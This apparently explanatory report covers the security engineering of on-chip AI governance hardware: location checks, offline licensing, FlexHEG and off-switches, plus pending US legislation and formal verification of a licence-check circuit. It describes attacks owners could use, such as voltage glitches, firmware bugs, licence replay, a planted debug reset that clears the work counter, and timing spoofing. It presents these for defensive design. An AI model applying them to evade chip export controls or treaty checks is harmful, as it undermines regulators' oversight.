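# AI-Assisted Security Engineering of On-Chip Governance Hardware and Firmware

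## What on-chip governance mechanisms are and why their security matters

On-chip governance mechanisms are hardware or firmware, in or around an AI chip, that report or limit what the chip's owner does with it. One mechanism might prove which country a chip is in, and another might stop the chip when its owner has used up a permitted amount of computation. Most current interest comes from the United States, which restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and has trouble enforcing the restriction once chips leave the country. Some researchers think governments that sign an agreement on AI could eventually use the chips to check each other's compliance.

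Chips are a convenient place to apply rules because training a leading AI system takes many thousands of them and only a few companies design them. But after the sale, a chip sits in its owner's building, often for years, and the owner may be the party that a governance mechanism is meant to constrain. The mechanism's value therefore depends on how well it resists a motivated attacker with physical access to the chip.

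### The chip, its firmware and its root of trust

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple arithmetic operations at once, mainly the matrix multiplications used in neural networks. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia is the largest seller. Its H100 and later Blackwell generation come up often in the policy debate.

Arithmetic units and memory take up most of the silicon, but the chip also contains several much smaller processors that start it, manage its power and temperature, and control access to memory. These processors run low-level code called firmware, which the manufacturer writes and can update after the sale. This makes firmware an attractive place to put a governance mechanism, because an update can reach chips that are already in data centres, while a change to the circuits has to wait for the next generation of chips.

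The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds its keys and on which every other security check depends. It usually consists of a security processor, a read-only memory whose contents are fixed at the factory, some cryptographic circuits and a bank of fuses, which are tiny cells that the manufacturer can write once and nobody can reset. The keys are used for digital signatures. Whoever holds a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the message has not changed, but cannot use that public key to produce signatures. An AI chip's root of trust typically holds a private key unique to that chip, which must never leave it, and a copy or fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key, which is not secret but must be impossible to replace.

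Secure boot is a start-up procedure that runs only firmware carrying a valid signature. Details vary between manufacturers, but the usual order is this:

1. When the power comes on, the security processor runs the code in the read-only memory. Nobody can rewrite this code, the manufacturer included, so a mistake in it is permanent.
2. That code loads the first piece of firmware from a flash memory chip, which often sits elsewhere on the circuit board, where an owner with modest equipment can rewrite it.
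3. The code computes a hash of the firmware (a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the firmware changes) and uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature on that hash.
4. It compares the firmware's version number with a minimum that the fuses record. Without this step an owner could reinstall an old release with a known hole in it, since the old signature is still valid.
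5. If both checks pass, the firmware runs and checks the next piece of code in the same way. If either fails, the chip stops.

A remote regulator cannot see any of this happening inside the chip, so it relies on attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the code it is running. The regulator's server sends the chip a new random number. The root of trust combines that number with the hashes of the firmware it loaded at start-up, signs the result with the chip's private key and sends it back. The server then checks the signature, checks the manufacturer's certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the hashes with a list of approved releases. Because the random number is new each time, the owner cannot record a valid response and replay it later.

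Attestation has two limits that affect every mechanism built on it. It shows only which code the chip loaded, and approved code can still contain bugs. It is also useless once someone has extracted the private key, because anyone with that key can sign false attestations on any computer.

### Four proposals

Location verification is the least ambitious of these ideas and the closest to use. In its main form, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds puts the chip at most 100 × t kilometres away, or 1,000 kilometres for a 10-millisecond reply. A careful verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, in case the owner has a radio link,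 and allow 1,500 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer, because no signal travels faster than light. A 2025 TechSpot article cites former engineer Tim Fist's estimate that the method would locate chips to the level of a country. The method depends on the private key staying in the chip. If an owner copies the key into a small device near a landmark in Singapore, the chip will appear to be in Singapore while it operates in Shenzhen.

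Offline licensing goes further and makes a chip stop working when its signed usage allowance is used up. The coming sections use its licence check as their running example. A licensing authority issues a short file that contains the chip's identity, an allowance of hours or operations, a serial number and the authority's signature. The firmware checks the signature, confirms that the identity matches and that the serial number is higher than the last one it accepted, and adds the allowance to a counter. The counter runs down as the chip works, and at zero the chip halts or slows drastically. The chip needs no network connection, since someone can carry the licence to it on a memory stick. A smuggled chip would keep running until its last licence ran out and then become useless, unless its new owner could forge a licence, reset the counter or make the firmware skip the check.

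FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is the most ambitious of the proposals. It adds a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that monitors the instructions and data passing in and out of an AI chip and can block work that breaks agreed rules. For example, a rule might forbid training runs above a certain size without permission. An owner could defeat this by wiring around the guarantee processor, so the design places it and the AI chip in a secure enclosure, a physical casing that shows tampering or disables the chip when someone tampers with it. The parties to an agreement can adopt new rules later and load them as signed updates. Because the guarantee processor is small and open to inspection, governments that distrust each other could each examine it. FlexHEG requires new hardware around every chip, and its rule-checking program has to be correct.

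The fourth proposal, embedded off-switches, addresses a weakness of the licence check, which gives an attacker a single target. The designer spreads hundreds or thousands of small security blocks among the chip's arithmetic circuits, and each block independently checks for a valid signed authorisation before the circuits around it will work. An attacker with laboratory equipment would gain almost nothing by disabling one block, and it would be very hard to disable thousands on a modern chip without wrecking it. This repetition protects well against physical attack of that kind but gives no protection against a mistake in the block's design, because every copy has the same mistake.

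These proposals also differ in how soon they could be deployed. Software and firmware can add location verification, and perhaps licensing, to existing chips, while FlexHEG requires new components and embedded off-switches require a new chip.

### Where things stand in December 2026

American legislation has so far gone only as far as location verification. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the action log in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's text, as reproduced in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware, physical measures and even periodic audits at the buyer's site. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to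 require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether it has been illegally diverted, as far as techniques feasible on the day of enactment allow. A further rule would require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached a prohibited recipient, or when there is evidence of tampering or spoofing.

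The Commerce Department would have two years to assess stronger, "enhanced" mechanisms and then up to two more to require them, but the committee changed "shall" to "may" in that provision, so the department might never require them. If the bill became law this month in that form, the basic requirement would fall due by December 2027 and the enhanced one might not come until December 2030. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, objects to these deadlines and also to the word "periodic", because an owner who can predict an inspection can move the chips beforehand. The second objection is a good one, and it applies to any mechanism that checks at known times. Supporters stress how little the bill would impose, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in favour of it, denies that it calls for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches.

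The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version would include the Act and two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three chip bills. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose consent was needed and expects the final text within days. In Faisal's summary, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a chip maker might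 still comply without changing the chip. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese firms' remote use of chips in data centres abroad, which location checks cannot prevent.

Nvidia's position has shifted over the same months. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and described its tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". On 12 November MIT Technology Review published an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill who has designed chips himself. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could track chips, but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the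 magazine. This is one interested politician's recollection, but it fits other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on H100 chips. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) also mentions demonstrations of the delay-based method on H100s.

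Nvidia's actions and statements have since settled much of the argument. Eighteen days after the interview, the company announced that neoclouds (cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Some kind of location check is therefore feasible, at least with customers who cooperate. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

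The most careful assessment of what such checks would achieve is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in September 2026. They judged the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found two worth pursuing, pings and physical inspections. Pings did better than other ways of locating a chip remotely, and better than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. Pings also cost less to scale up than physical inspections. The paper recommends letting companies try different approaches at first. It would make one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even when the chip changes hands several times, and have a certified third party run the landmark servers so that no company with a stake in the result controls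 the measurement. The paper concludes that the system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost", produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but that it has significant shortcomings the debate has neglected.

### A mechanism that exists and a mechanism that withstands its owner

When Nvidia, the trade association and Foster argue about feasibility, they mostly mean whether a manufacturer can build and ship a mechanism. A mechanism that ships may still fail after a capable owner has spent six months trying to break it, and a demonstration on an H100 in a laboratory where nobody is attacking it provides almost no evidence about whether it would. The clauses of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes would require reports of tampering, but they don't specify what level of attack a mechanism must survive.

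The licence check is much easier to write than to secure. A competent firmware team could quickly write a working version that verifies a signature, compares two numbers and decrements a counter. But an owner who wants to defeat it needs only one successful attack, so the defender has to block every route. If secure boot had a flaw, the owner could remove the check by rewriting the flash memory. A malformed licence file might crash the code that reads it and give the owner control. A well-timed voltage spike might make the processor skip the instruction that halts the chip, and measurements of power use might reveal a key. The owner might also open the package and restore the counter.

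Most security engineering protects a device's owner from outsiders, so it offers limited reassurance about mechanisms that must withstand the owner. Games consoles are a closer comparison, since the manufacturer wants to control what the owner runs, and their security record is discouraging. In 2018 hackers published a flaw in the read-only start-up code of the Nvidia processor in the Nintendo Switch. The flaw let owners run any code, and Nvidia could not fix it in consoles already sold. The owner of a smuggled AI cluster would have far more money at stake than a console hobbyist, and a method that works on one chip will often work on every chip of the same model.

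How strong a mechanism must be depends on what people rely on it to do and on whether the chip's owner cares about getting caught. If regulators want leads, as CSET suggests, a location check that catches careless smugglers is useful even though skilled ones evade it. A licence meant to disable a stolen cluster, or a mechanism that enforces a treaty limit on training, has to work against skilled evaders too. Legislation may soon call for mechanisms this strong. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he plans a bill for the new year under which advanced GPUs would need a verified licence to operate. Once chips need permission to run, everyone who holds a smuggled one has a strong motive to break the mechanism.

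Making on-chip governance mechanisms withstand attacks by the chips' owners takes a lot of skilled engineering, from checking circuits to designing casings. AI systems already do some of this work. Can the coding, proof-writing and bug-finding assistants available in December 2026 do enough of it to make the mechanisms trustworthy, or is much stronger AI needed?

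## What must be protected, and from whom

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes three settings by how much attackers would spend to defeat a governance mechanism and how much they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to avoid getting caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes these definitions.

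### Covert and open adversaries

A cloud company that wants to avoid some paperwork is unlikely to hire a laboratory to attack its chips. Against such an owner, the secure boot and signed firmware already in leading chips may be enough, if the manufacturer has configured them properly.

An AI developer with a lot to gain from breaking a rule is a more serious opponent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) treats developers under domestic regulation as covert adversaries and compares them to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped to rig cars to pass emissions tests. Against such developers, a casing that doesn't keep attackers out can be enough, as long as nobody can open it without leaving signs of tampering. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips and has tampered with 500. An inspector who examines 60 chips at random and always recognises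 tampering has a chance of about 0.95^60, or 5%, of finding none of the 500. An inspector who recognises tampering only half the time would still catch the owner with a probability of about 78%.

This reasoning has two weak points. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner can report a few tampered chips as lost. More importantly, an attack through a firmware bug leaves no mark on the casing. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to look for such bugs, or buy information about them, partly because a company that exploits one can plausibly deny it. Good seals therefore give a covert adversary a reason to attack the software instead, so the firmware has to be correct even where inspections are frequent.

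Tamper evidence does not stop an adversary that does not hide its tampering. A government that has left a treaty will not admit inspectors, and a broken seal would only confirm what it has already announced. The chip has to disable itself before the attacker reaches its critical circuits. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes possible responses ranging from erasing secrets to permanent self-destruction. Petrie and Aarne tie the choice between tamper evidence and self-disablement to what the chip's owner is promising. Tamper evidence is enough for a claim about what a chip has done, since large-scale cheating will come to light. A promise about what the chip will do needs self-disablement, because otherwise the owner can break the promise whenever it chooses.

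Smuggled chips fall between these cases. The smuggler hides, as a covert adversary does, but inspectors don't know where to find the chips. CNAS says tamper evidence could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. A licence check aimed at smugglers has to work without inspections and withstand whatever attacks they can afford. Those attacks could be well funded. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) takes as its main threat a clandestine project with a budget of around $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips.

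*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers by capability instead. Companies would mostly attack firmware and licence-checking code. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage, and states could edit its circuits with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Ansari argues that states could not repeat such laboratory work on thousands of chips, so the right standard is tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Tamper evidence is a reasonable standard while a state admits inspectors, but it gives no protection once the state stops admitting them.

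### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari also reviewed the published proposals, grouped them into 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement), and rated their readiness on four levels. Mechanisms rated "currently deployable" have working prototypes or products. Those rated "near-term" still need engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that nobody has a clear way to build it. Several mechanisms have variants at different levels.

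| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' records; workload classification; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud access control; export controls; licensing through reports to regulators |
| Near-term | Evasion-resistant workload classification; customer identity checks; location tracking by software; chip registry | Attestation with commercial hardware | Limits on networking outside the chip; controls on chipmaking supplies |
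| Requires R&D | On-chip metering | Workload attestation; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists states | Off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Approval of training runs by several parties | Networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

None of the entries in the top row depends on a governance mechanism in the chip. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. The paper lists six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification, and four of them still require R&D: on-chip metering (counting a chip's operations), proof of training (records that let an inspector re-run parts of a training run), FlexHEG and off-switches. Governments can use the other two, physical inspection and controls on chipmaking supplies, at least partly today.

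Ansari acknowledges that these ratings are one author's reading of the literature. They also date from April 2026, before Nvidia announced that cloud companies abroad would have to use its location software. In the table, attestation is near-term on commercial hardware but requires R&D once it has to resist a state, a difference that a single rating would hide. Ansari makes the same distinction for location tracking, between software methods and hardware with strong tamper resistance. Engineers already know how to build both functions but still need to harden them.

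*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that offline licensing does not exist on current hardware and cannot be added to chips that lack suitable firmware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argued from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 probably has what a basic version of offline licensing needs: firmware verification, protection against a return to older firmware, and some memory that is hard to alter. Petrie accepted that this version would be vulnerable to physical attack.

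### What FlexHEG has to guarantee

FlexHEG has the strictest security requirements of the proposals, because governments that distrust each other would have to rely on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls for devices that are fully open source, auditable and robust even to tampering by states, though it allows that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne turn this into specific goals. Those that concern security are:

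- Attacks that do not open the device must fail, since an owner could repeat them cheaply on many chips.
- Attacks that do open the device must leave evidence, to deter covert adversaries, or permanently disable the AI chip, to deter open ones.
- Devices must encrypt their messages to each other and verify who sent them.
- Stored data must stay confidential, even from someone with scanning equipment, so that nobody can steal a key and sign false claims.
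- Rules may change only when enough of the parties named in advance authorise the change.
- The device must contain no hidden means of surveillance or control, and no deliberate security flaws.
- Third parties must be able to verify that the device works as its designers describe.

The last two protect the owner. In his talk *flexHEG*, David "Davidad" Dalrymple, who originated the concept, divides the guarantees between the owner and the governing authority. The owner must be able to trust that the device will not leak data or interfere with computations, even after later updates. The authority must be able to trust that it can block forbidden computations whatever the owner does, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. But the authority may block only what its published rules forbid, and it must have no secret way to shut a customer down. Davidad also wants every function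 to work on a computer with no outgoing connection, so that a location check cannot also be used for spying.

These demands matter for adoption as well as fairness. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that had a built-in way for American agencies to listen to calls and was never widely used. A rival government would have even more reason to refuse such a chip. Petrie and Aarne mention that a hidden function could sabotage another country's AI development, in the style of Stuxnet, by introducing small, unpredictable errors.

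The update mechanism is the hardest part for an owner to trust. Davidad wants the rules to be changeable as often as every ten minutes in an emergency, and no owner could audit code at that pace. Protection against spying would therefore have to come from a part of the device that no update can change, and that part would have to be correct from the start. Publishing the design lets an owner inspect it, although O'Gara and colleagues note that chip designers may fear this would make attacks easier. Ensuring that a particular chip matches the published design is a manufacturing problem.

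Petrie and Aarne also ask for few false alarms, which matters for a device that can destroy the chip it guards. The requirement is less strict than it sounds. At one false alarm per thousand chips a year, a cluster of 16,000 chips would lose 16 a year, whereas Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on a cluster of that size.

### The licence check in full

Like Petrie's firmware design, the licence check described earlier keeps a single number that rises and falls. A version with two numbers is easier to secure, because both only rise and the hardware can forbid any decrease. A work counter rises by one for each unit of work, such as a clock cycle, and an allowance register holds the total amount of work that all the chip's licences have permitted. The chip also stores its own identity and the sequence number of the last licence it accepted. It must retain all four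 values when it loses power.

Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 clock cycles, just under six days of work at two billion cycles a second. When a licence arrives, the firmware takes these steps and discards the licence if any check fails:

1. It checks the signature with the authority's public key.
2. It checks that the identity in the licence matches the chip's own.
3. It checks that the sequence number is larger than the last one it accepted.
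4. It stores the new sequence number.
5. It adds the allowance to the allowance register.

Meanwhile a circuit compares the counter with the register and stops the arithmetic units when the counter reaches it.

The security of this scheme depends on small details. If the firmware raised the allowance before storing the sequence number, an owner could cut the power between the two steps and present the same licence again. In the order above, an owner who cuts the power at that moment loses a licence and gains nothing. Step 3 is just as easy to get wrong. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any licence number lower than the last one used. Read literally, that rule accepts an equal number, so one licence would work forever. Petrie's design requires a larger number, a difference of one character in code.

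A secure licence check has four properties:

- P1: Only a validly signed licence raises the allowance.
- P2: No licence works twice, on the same chip or on another.
- P3: Work stops when the counter reaches the allowance.
- P4: The counter never goes down.

P4 is harder to achieve than it looks because flash memory is too slow, and wears out too quickly, for the chip to save the counter after every cycle. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving it at intervals, for example once an hour, with a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest value when the power fails. An owner who disabled the capacitor could cut the power after 59 minutes, restart from the old value and repeat this indefinitely. O'Gara and colleagues also mention rounding the counter up at each start-up. Rounding up by a full hour's work would prevent this attack, but it would also overcount the work of honest owners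 who restart often.

The four properties do not cover everything a regulator or an owner would want. A chip whose counter is stuck satisfies all of them and runs forever, so P3 is useful only if every unit of work raises the counter. A chip that never works also satisfies them, so they do not assure the owner of a working chip. The properties would still hold if someone stole the authority's private key, because the forged licences would carry valid signatures. To guard against theft, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators. An owner could also save up licences for a time when the authority stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

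### Four ways to break it

Some failures come from the chip's logic. P4 fails if a reset signal intended for factory testing also clears the counter. P3 fails if data can reach some of the arithmetic units without passing through the circuit that stops those units, an attack that Petrie's off-switch paper calls execution bypass. The defence is formal verification of the RTL before tape-out, backed by testing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security features could require replacing millions of expensive chips.

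Firmware carries out the five steps above, so P1 and P2 depend mostly on it. A bug might make the comparison in step 3 wrong, or might let an overlong licence file overwrite nearby memory so that the owner can run code that raises the allowance at will. Engineers can prove that the firmware meets its specification, or search for bugs and release patches. Patches are a weaker defence here than usual, because an owner who benefits from a bug will not install them. The authority can demand an attestation of the new firmware before it issues another licence, but an owner who can already raise the allowance no longer needs a licence.

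Leakage and faults can defeat a chip whose logic and firmware are both correct. Leakage matters less for the licence check, because the chip verifies licences with a public key and so holds no secret that would let an owner forge them. Attestation and location checks do depend on a private key in the chip, which power measurements might reveal. Faults threaten the licence check directly. In the usual attack on secure boot, which Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker replaces the firmware, then applies a voltage spike as the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. The same method could break P1 at step 1, or P3 when the chip compares the counter with the allowance. Designers respond with cryptographic code whose timing does not depend on the key, repeated checks at random moments, and circuits that detect voltage spikes. These take up space, and Ansari doubts that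 they would fit in the roughly 40,000 transistors that Petrie allots to each security block.

Physical tampering means altering the chip or reading it directly. An owner might cut the wire that advances the counter, or rewrite the memory that stores its value. The main defences are tamper evidence and secure enclosures. Spreading the check over many circuits also helps. Petrie points out that the smallest features of an advanced AI chip are finer than most common ion-beam tools can resolve.

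Existing chips have little of this protection. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its confidential-computing features, which hold the chip's keys, to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They propose identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. In their test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, a program that measures these differences identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and running it twice raised this to 100%. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds. Over optical fibre, that is enough time to move the chip up to 2,900 kilometres farther away without its reply arriving later. Tee and Happel acknowledge this kind of attack and call for more testing.

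Attackers can also combine these methods. An attacker might spend months in a laboratory extracting the firmware from one chip, find a bug in it, and exploit that bug on every chip of the same model without a laboratory. Ansari's argument that physical attacks do not scale holds only if nothing the attacker learns from the first chip works on the next.

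## Checking the chip's logic before manufacture

Manufacturers cannot patch a circuit after the sale, so they have to find mistakes in a chip's logic before tape-out, when they send the design to the factory. Changing the design after that is expensive.

Engineers write a chip's design at register-transfer level (RTL), as source code that defines what each register (a small store of bits) will hold after the next clock tick. The code is usually in Verilog or its successor, SystemVerilog. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that checking the design, known as verification, takes 60–70% of a chip's development cost and schedule. It also cites an industry study in which verification teams averaged over 14 engineers at their peak, compared with about 12 designers.

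### Testing and proving the licence check

Engineers check a chip's logic mostly by simulation. A program runs the RTL on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Engineers write some tests by hand, generate others at random and measure how much of the design the tests exercise. Simulation can handle a whole chip, but it checks only the behaviour that the tests trigger.

The counting part of the licence check fits in a few lines of SystemVerilog:

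```systemverilog
assign alu_en = alu_req && (work_cnt < allow_reg);

always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (!por_n)        work_cnt <= saved_cnt;
  else if (dbg_rst)  work_cnt <= 0;            // planted bug
  else if (alu_en)   work_cnt <= work_cnt + 1;
```

The first line lets the arithmetic units run only when there is work to do and the work counter is below the allowance register. The other lines set the counter at each tick. During power-on, when `por_n` is 0, the counter reloads the value the chip saved before it lost power. After that, it rises by one whenever the arithmetic units run. The line with the comment is a planted bug that makes a factory-testing reset from the debug port clear the counter too.

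Suppose the debug port sends this signal only after it receives one particular 32-bit command. A random test would send that command about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so simulation would almost certainly miss the bug unless an engineer thought to test that command.

An assertion, which is one checkable property of a design in a formal language, does not depend on anyone thinking of the right test. P3 (work stops when the counter reaches the allowance) and P4 (the counter never goes down) look like this:

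```systemverilog
P3: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!por_n)
      work_cnt >= allow_reg |-> !alu_en);

P4: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!por_n)
      1 |=> work_cnt >= $past(work_cnt));
```

Both apply at every clock tick except during power-on. `|->` means that if the left side is true, the right side must be true in the same tick. With `|=>`, the right side must be true in the next tick. `$past` gives a signal's value one tick earlier.

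A simulator can watch these assertions while it runs tests, but a model checker tries to prove them. It treats every input as an unknown, turns the design and the opposite of the assertion into one large logical formula, and has a solver search for values that make the formula true. Any such values are a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks the assertion. For P4 the model checker would return a trace like this one, with small numbers for readability:

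| Tick | `por_n` | `dbg_rst` | `work_cnt` | `allow_reg` | `alu_en` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At tick 1 the chip has used its whole allowance and halted. The debug reset then clears the counter, which violates P4, and at tick 2 the chip is working again. An owner could repeat this reset after every halt and never need another licence.

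P3 passes on the faulty design because the chip stops whenever the counter reaches the allowance. P4 can also miss the fault. Engineers often suspend assertions during any reset because registers change abruptly then. If the `disable iff` clause of P4 covered `dbg_rst` as well as the power-on reset, the model checker would ignore the tick where the fault occurs and report P4 as proved.

### State explosion

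A counterexample three ticks long is easy to find, but proving that none exists at any length is much harder, because a design with n bits of memory can have up to 2^n states. If the counter and the allowance register have 64 bits each, those two registers alone allow 2^128 combinations, or about 3 × 10^38. Engineers call this growth "state explosion".

One response is to settle for a bounded proof, which shows that nothing goes wrong in the first k ticks after start-up. Bounded proofs are good at finding bugs, but on a chip running at two billion ticks a second, 64 ticks cover only 32 nanoseconds.

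Unbounded proofs usually rely on induction. The model checker shows that the assertion holds at the start, and that whenever it holds in one state (or in several consecutive states), it also holds in the next. This avoids listing the states, but in the second step the solver may start from any state that satisfies the assertion, including states the chip can never reach.

The licence check runs into this problem after a small change to the design. Testing whether a number is zero takes less circuitry than comparing two 64-bit numbers, so a designer might add a register called `left` that falls by one with each unit of work, and let the arithmetic units run until it reaches zero. The new design is correct, but the induction for P3 fails. The solver offers a state in which the counter is one below the allowance and `left` is 5. P3 holds in that state, but one tick later the counter has reached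 the allowance, `left` is 4 and the units are still running. No real chip could get into this state, but P3 by itself does not exclude it. The engineer therefore adds a helper assertion, also called an invariant or lemma:

```systemverilog
H: assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (!por_n)
     {1'b0, work_cnt} + left == allow_reg);
```

The leading zero gives the sum an extra bit so it cannot wrap around. H holds at the start if the chip reloads the values it saved. Each unit of work preserves H because one term of the sum rises as the other falls. A new licence also preserves H because it adds the same amount to `left` and `allow_reg`. H implies P3, since `left` must be zero once the counter equals the allowance. The proof now takes one step of induction, however large the numbers are.

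Finding such helpers is the skilled part of the job. Engineers also split a proof into cases, or prove parts of the design separately and combine the results. Proving P3 on a real AI chip requires this kind of division because the property has to hold for thousands of arithmetic units. An engineer could prove that a single unit does nothing when its enable signal is off, and separately that every unit's enable signal comes from the licence circuit.

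### Proving that a secret stays secret

P3 and P4 restrict the values that signals may take. A rule that the chip's private key must never leak needs a different method, because an output of 1 is harmless unless it would have been 0 with a different key. Information-flow tracking gives every signal a label and marks the bits of the key as secret. A gate passes the label on only if its secret input can affect its output. For an AND gate with inputs a and b, whose labels are s_a and s_b, the output's label is:

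(s_a AND b) OR (s_b AND a) OR (s_a AND s_b)

When b is public and equal to 0, for instance, the output is 0 whatever a is, so it reveals nothing about a. The model checker then tries to prove that no secret label ever reaches a public output. Engineers can instead model two copies of the chip with different keys but the same public inputs, and prove that their public outputs always match. This gives fewer false alarms but doubles the size of the design being checked. With either method, engineers must exempt outputs that are supposed to depend on the key, such as attestation signatures, and an exemption that is too broad can hide a real leak.

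*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) applied information-flow tracking to a deliberately faulty version of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust. It found that software could read parts of an encryption key through an ordinary register.

The same method works in reverse to protect a value from interference. An engineer could label the debug port as untrusted and try to prove that the label never reaches the work counter. This check would expose the planted bug and any other route from the debug port to the counter, even if nobody had thought about resets.

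### What experts have proved about a small security processor

CHERIoT-Ibex is an open-source 32-bit processor core from Microsoft. It attaches to every memory pointer a set of permissions and the range of addresses the pointer may reach, and the hardware must ensure that no program can widen either. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) compares the core's RTL with a formal specification of every instruction. It uses Jasper, Cadence's commercial model checker, to prove that the core's sequence of memory reads and writes matches the specification, however long a program runs.

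They found around 30 bugs, four of which let a program widen a pointer's range or permissions. One was in the check that a memory access stays below the top of the pointer's range. The circuit compared the address with the top of the range minus the width of the access. When the top was 0 and the width was 4 bytes, the subtraction wrapped around to 2^32 − 4, so the circuit allowed accesses far outside the range.

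The proofs depended on the methods described above. Ploix and colleagues handled each type of instruction separately and assumed that memory always responds within 10 ticks. Their most useful helper assertion stated that every stored pointer is well formed. The model checker proved it in about two minutes once the researchers had divided it among the core's blocks. They found nearly all their helper assertions by hand, studying the unreachable states that made inductions fail.

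The same methods found a bug in the original Ibex core, which already had extensive tests. After one kind of instruction changed the memory-protection settings, the core checked the next instruction against the old settings. This matters for governance hardware because Ibex is the main processor in the OpenTitan root of trust (lowRISC, *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex*, 2025).

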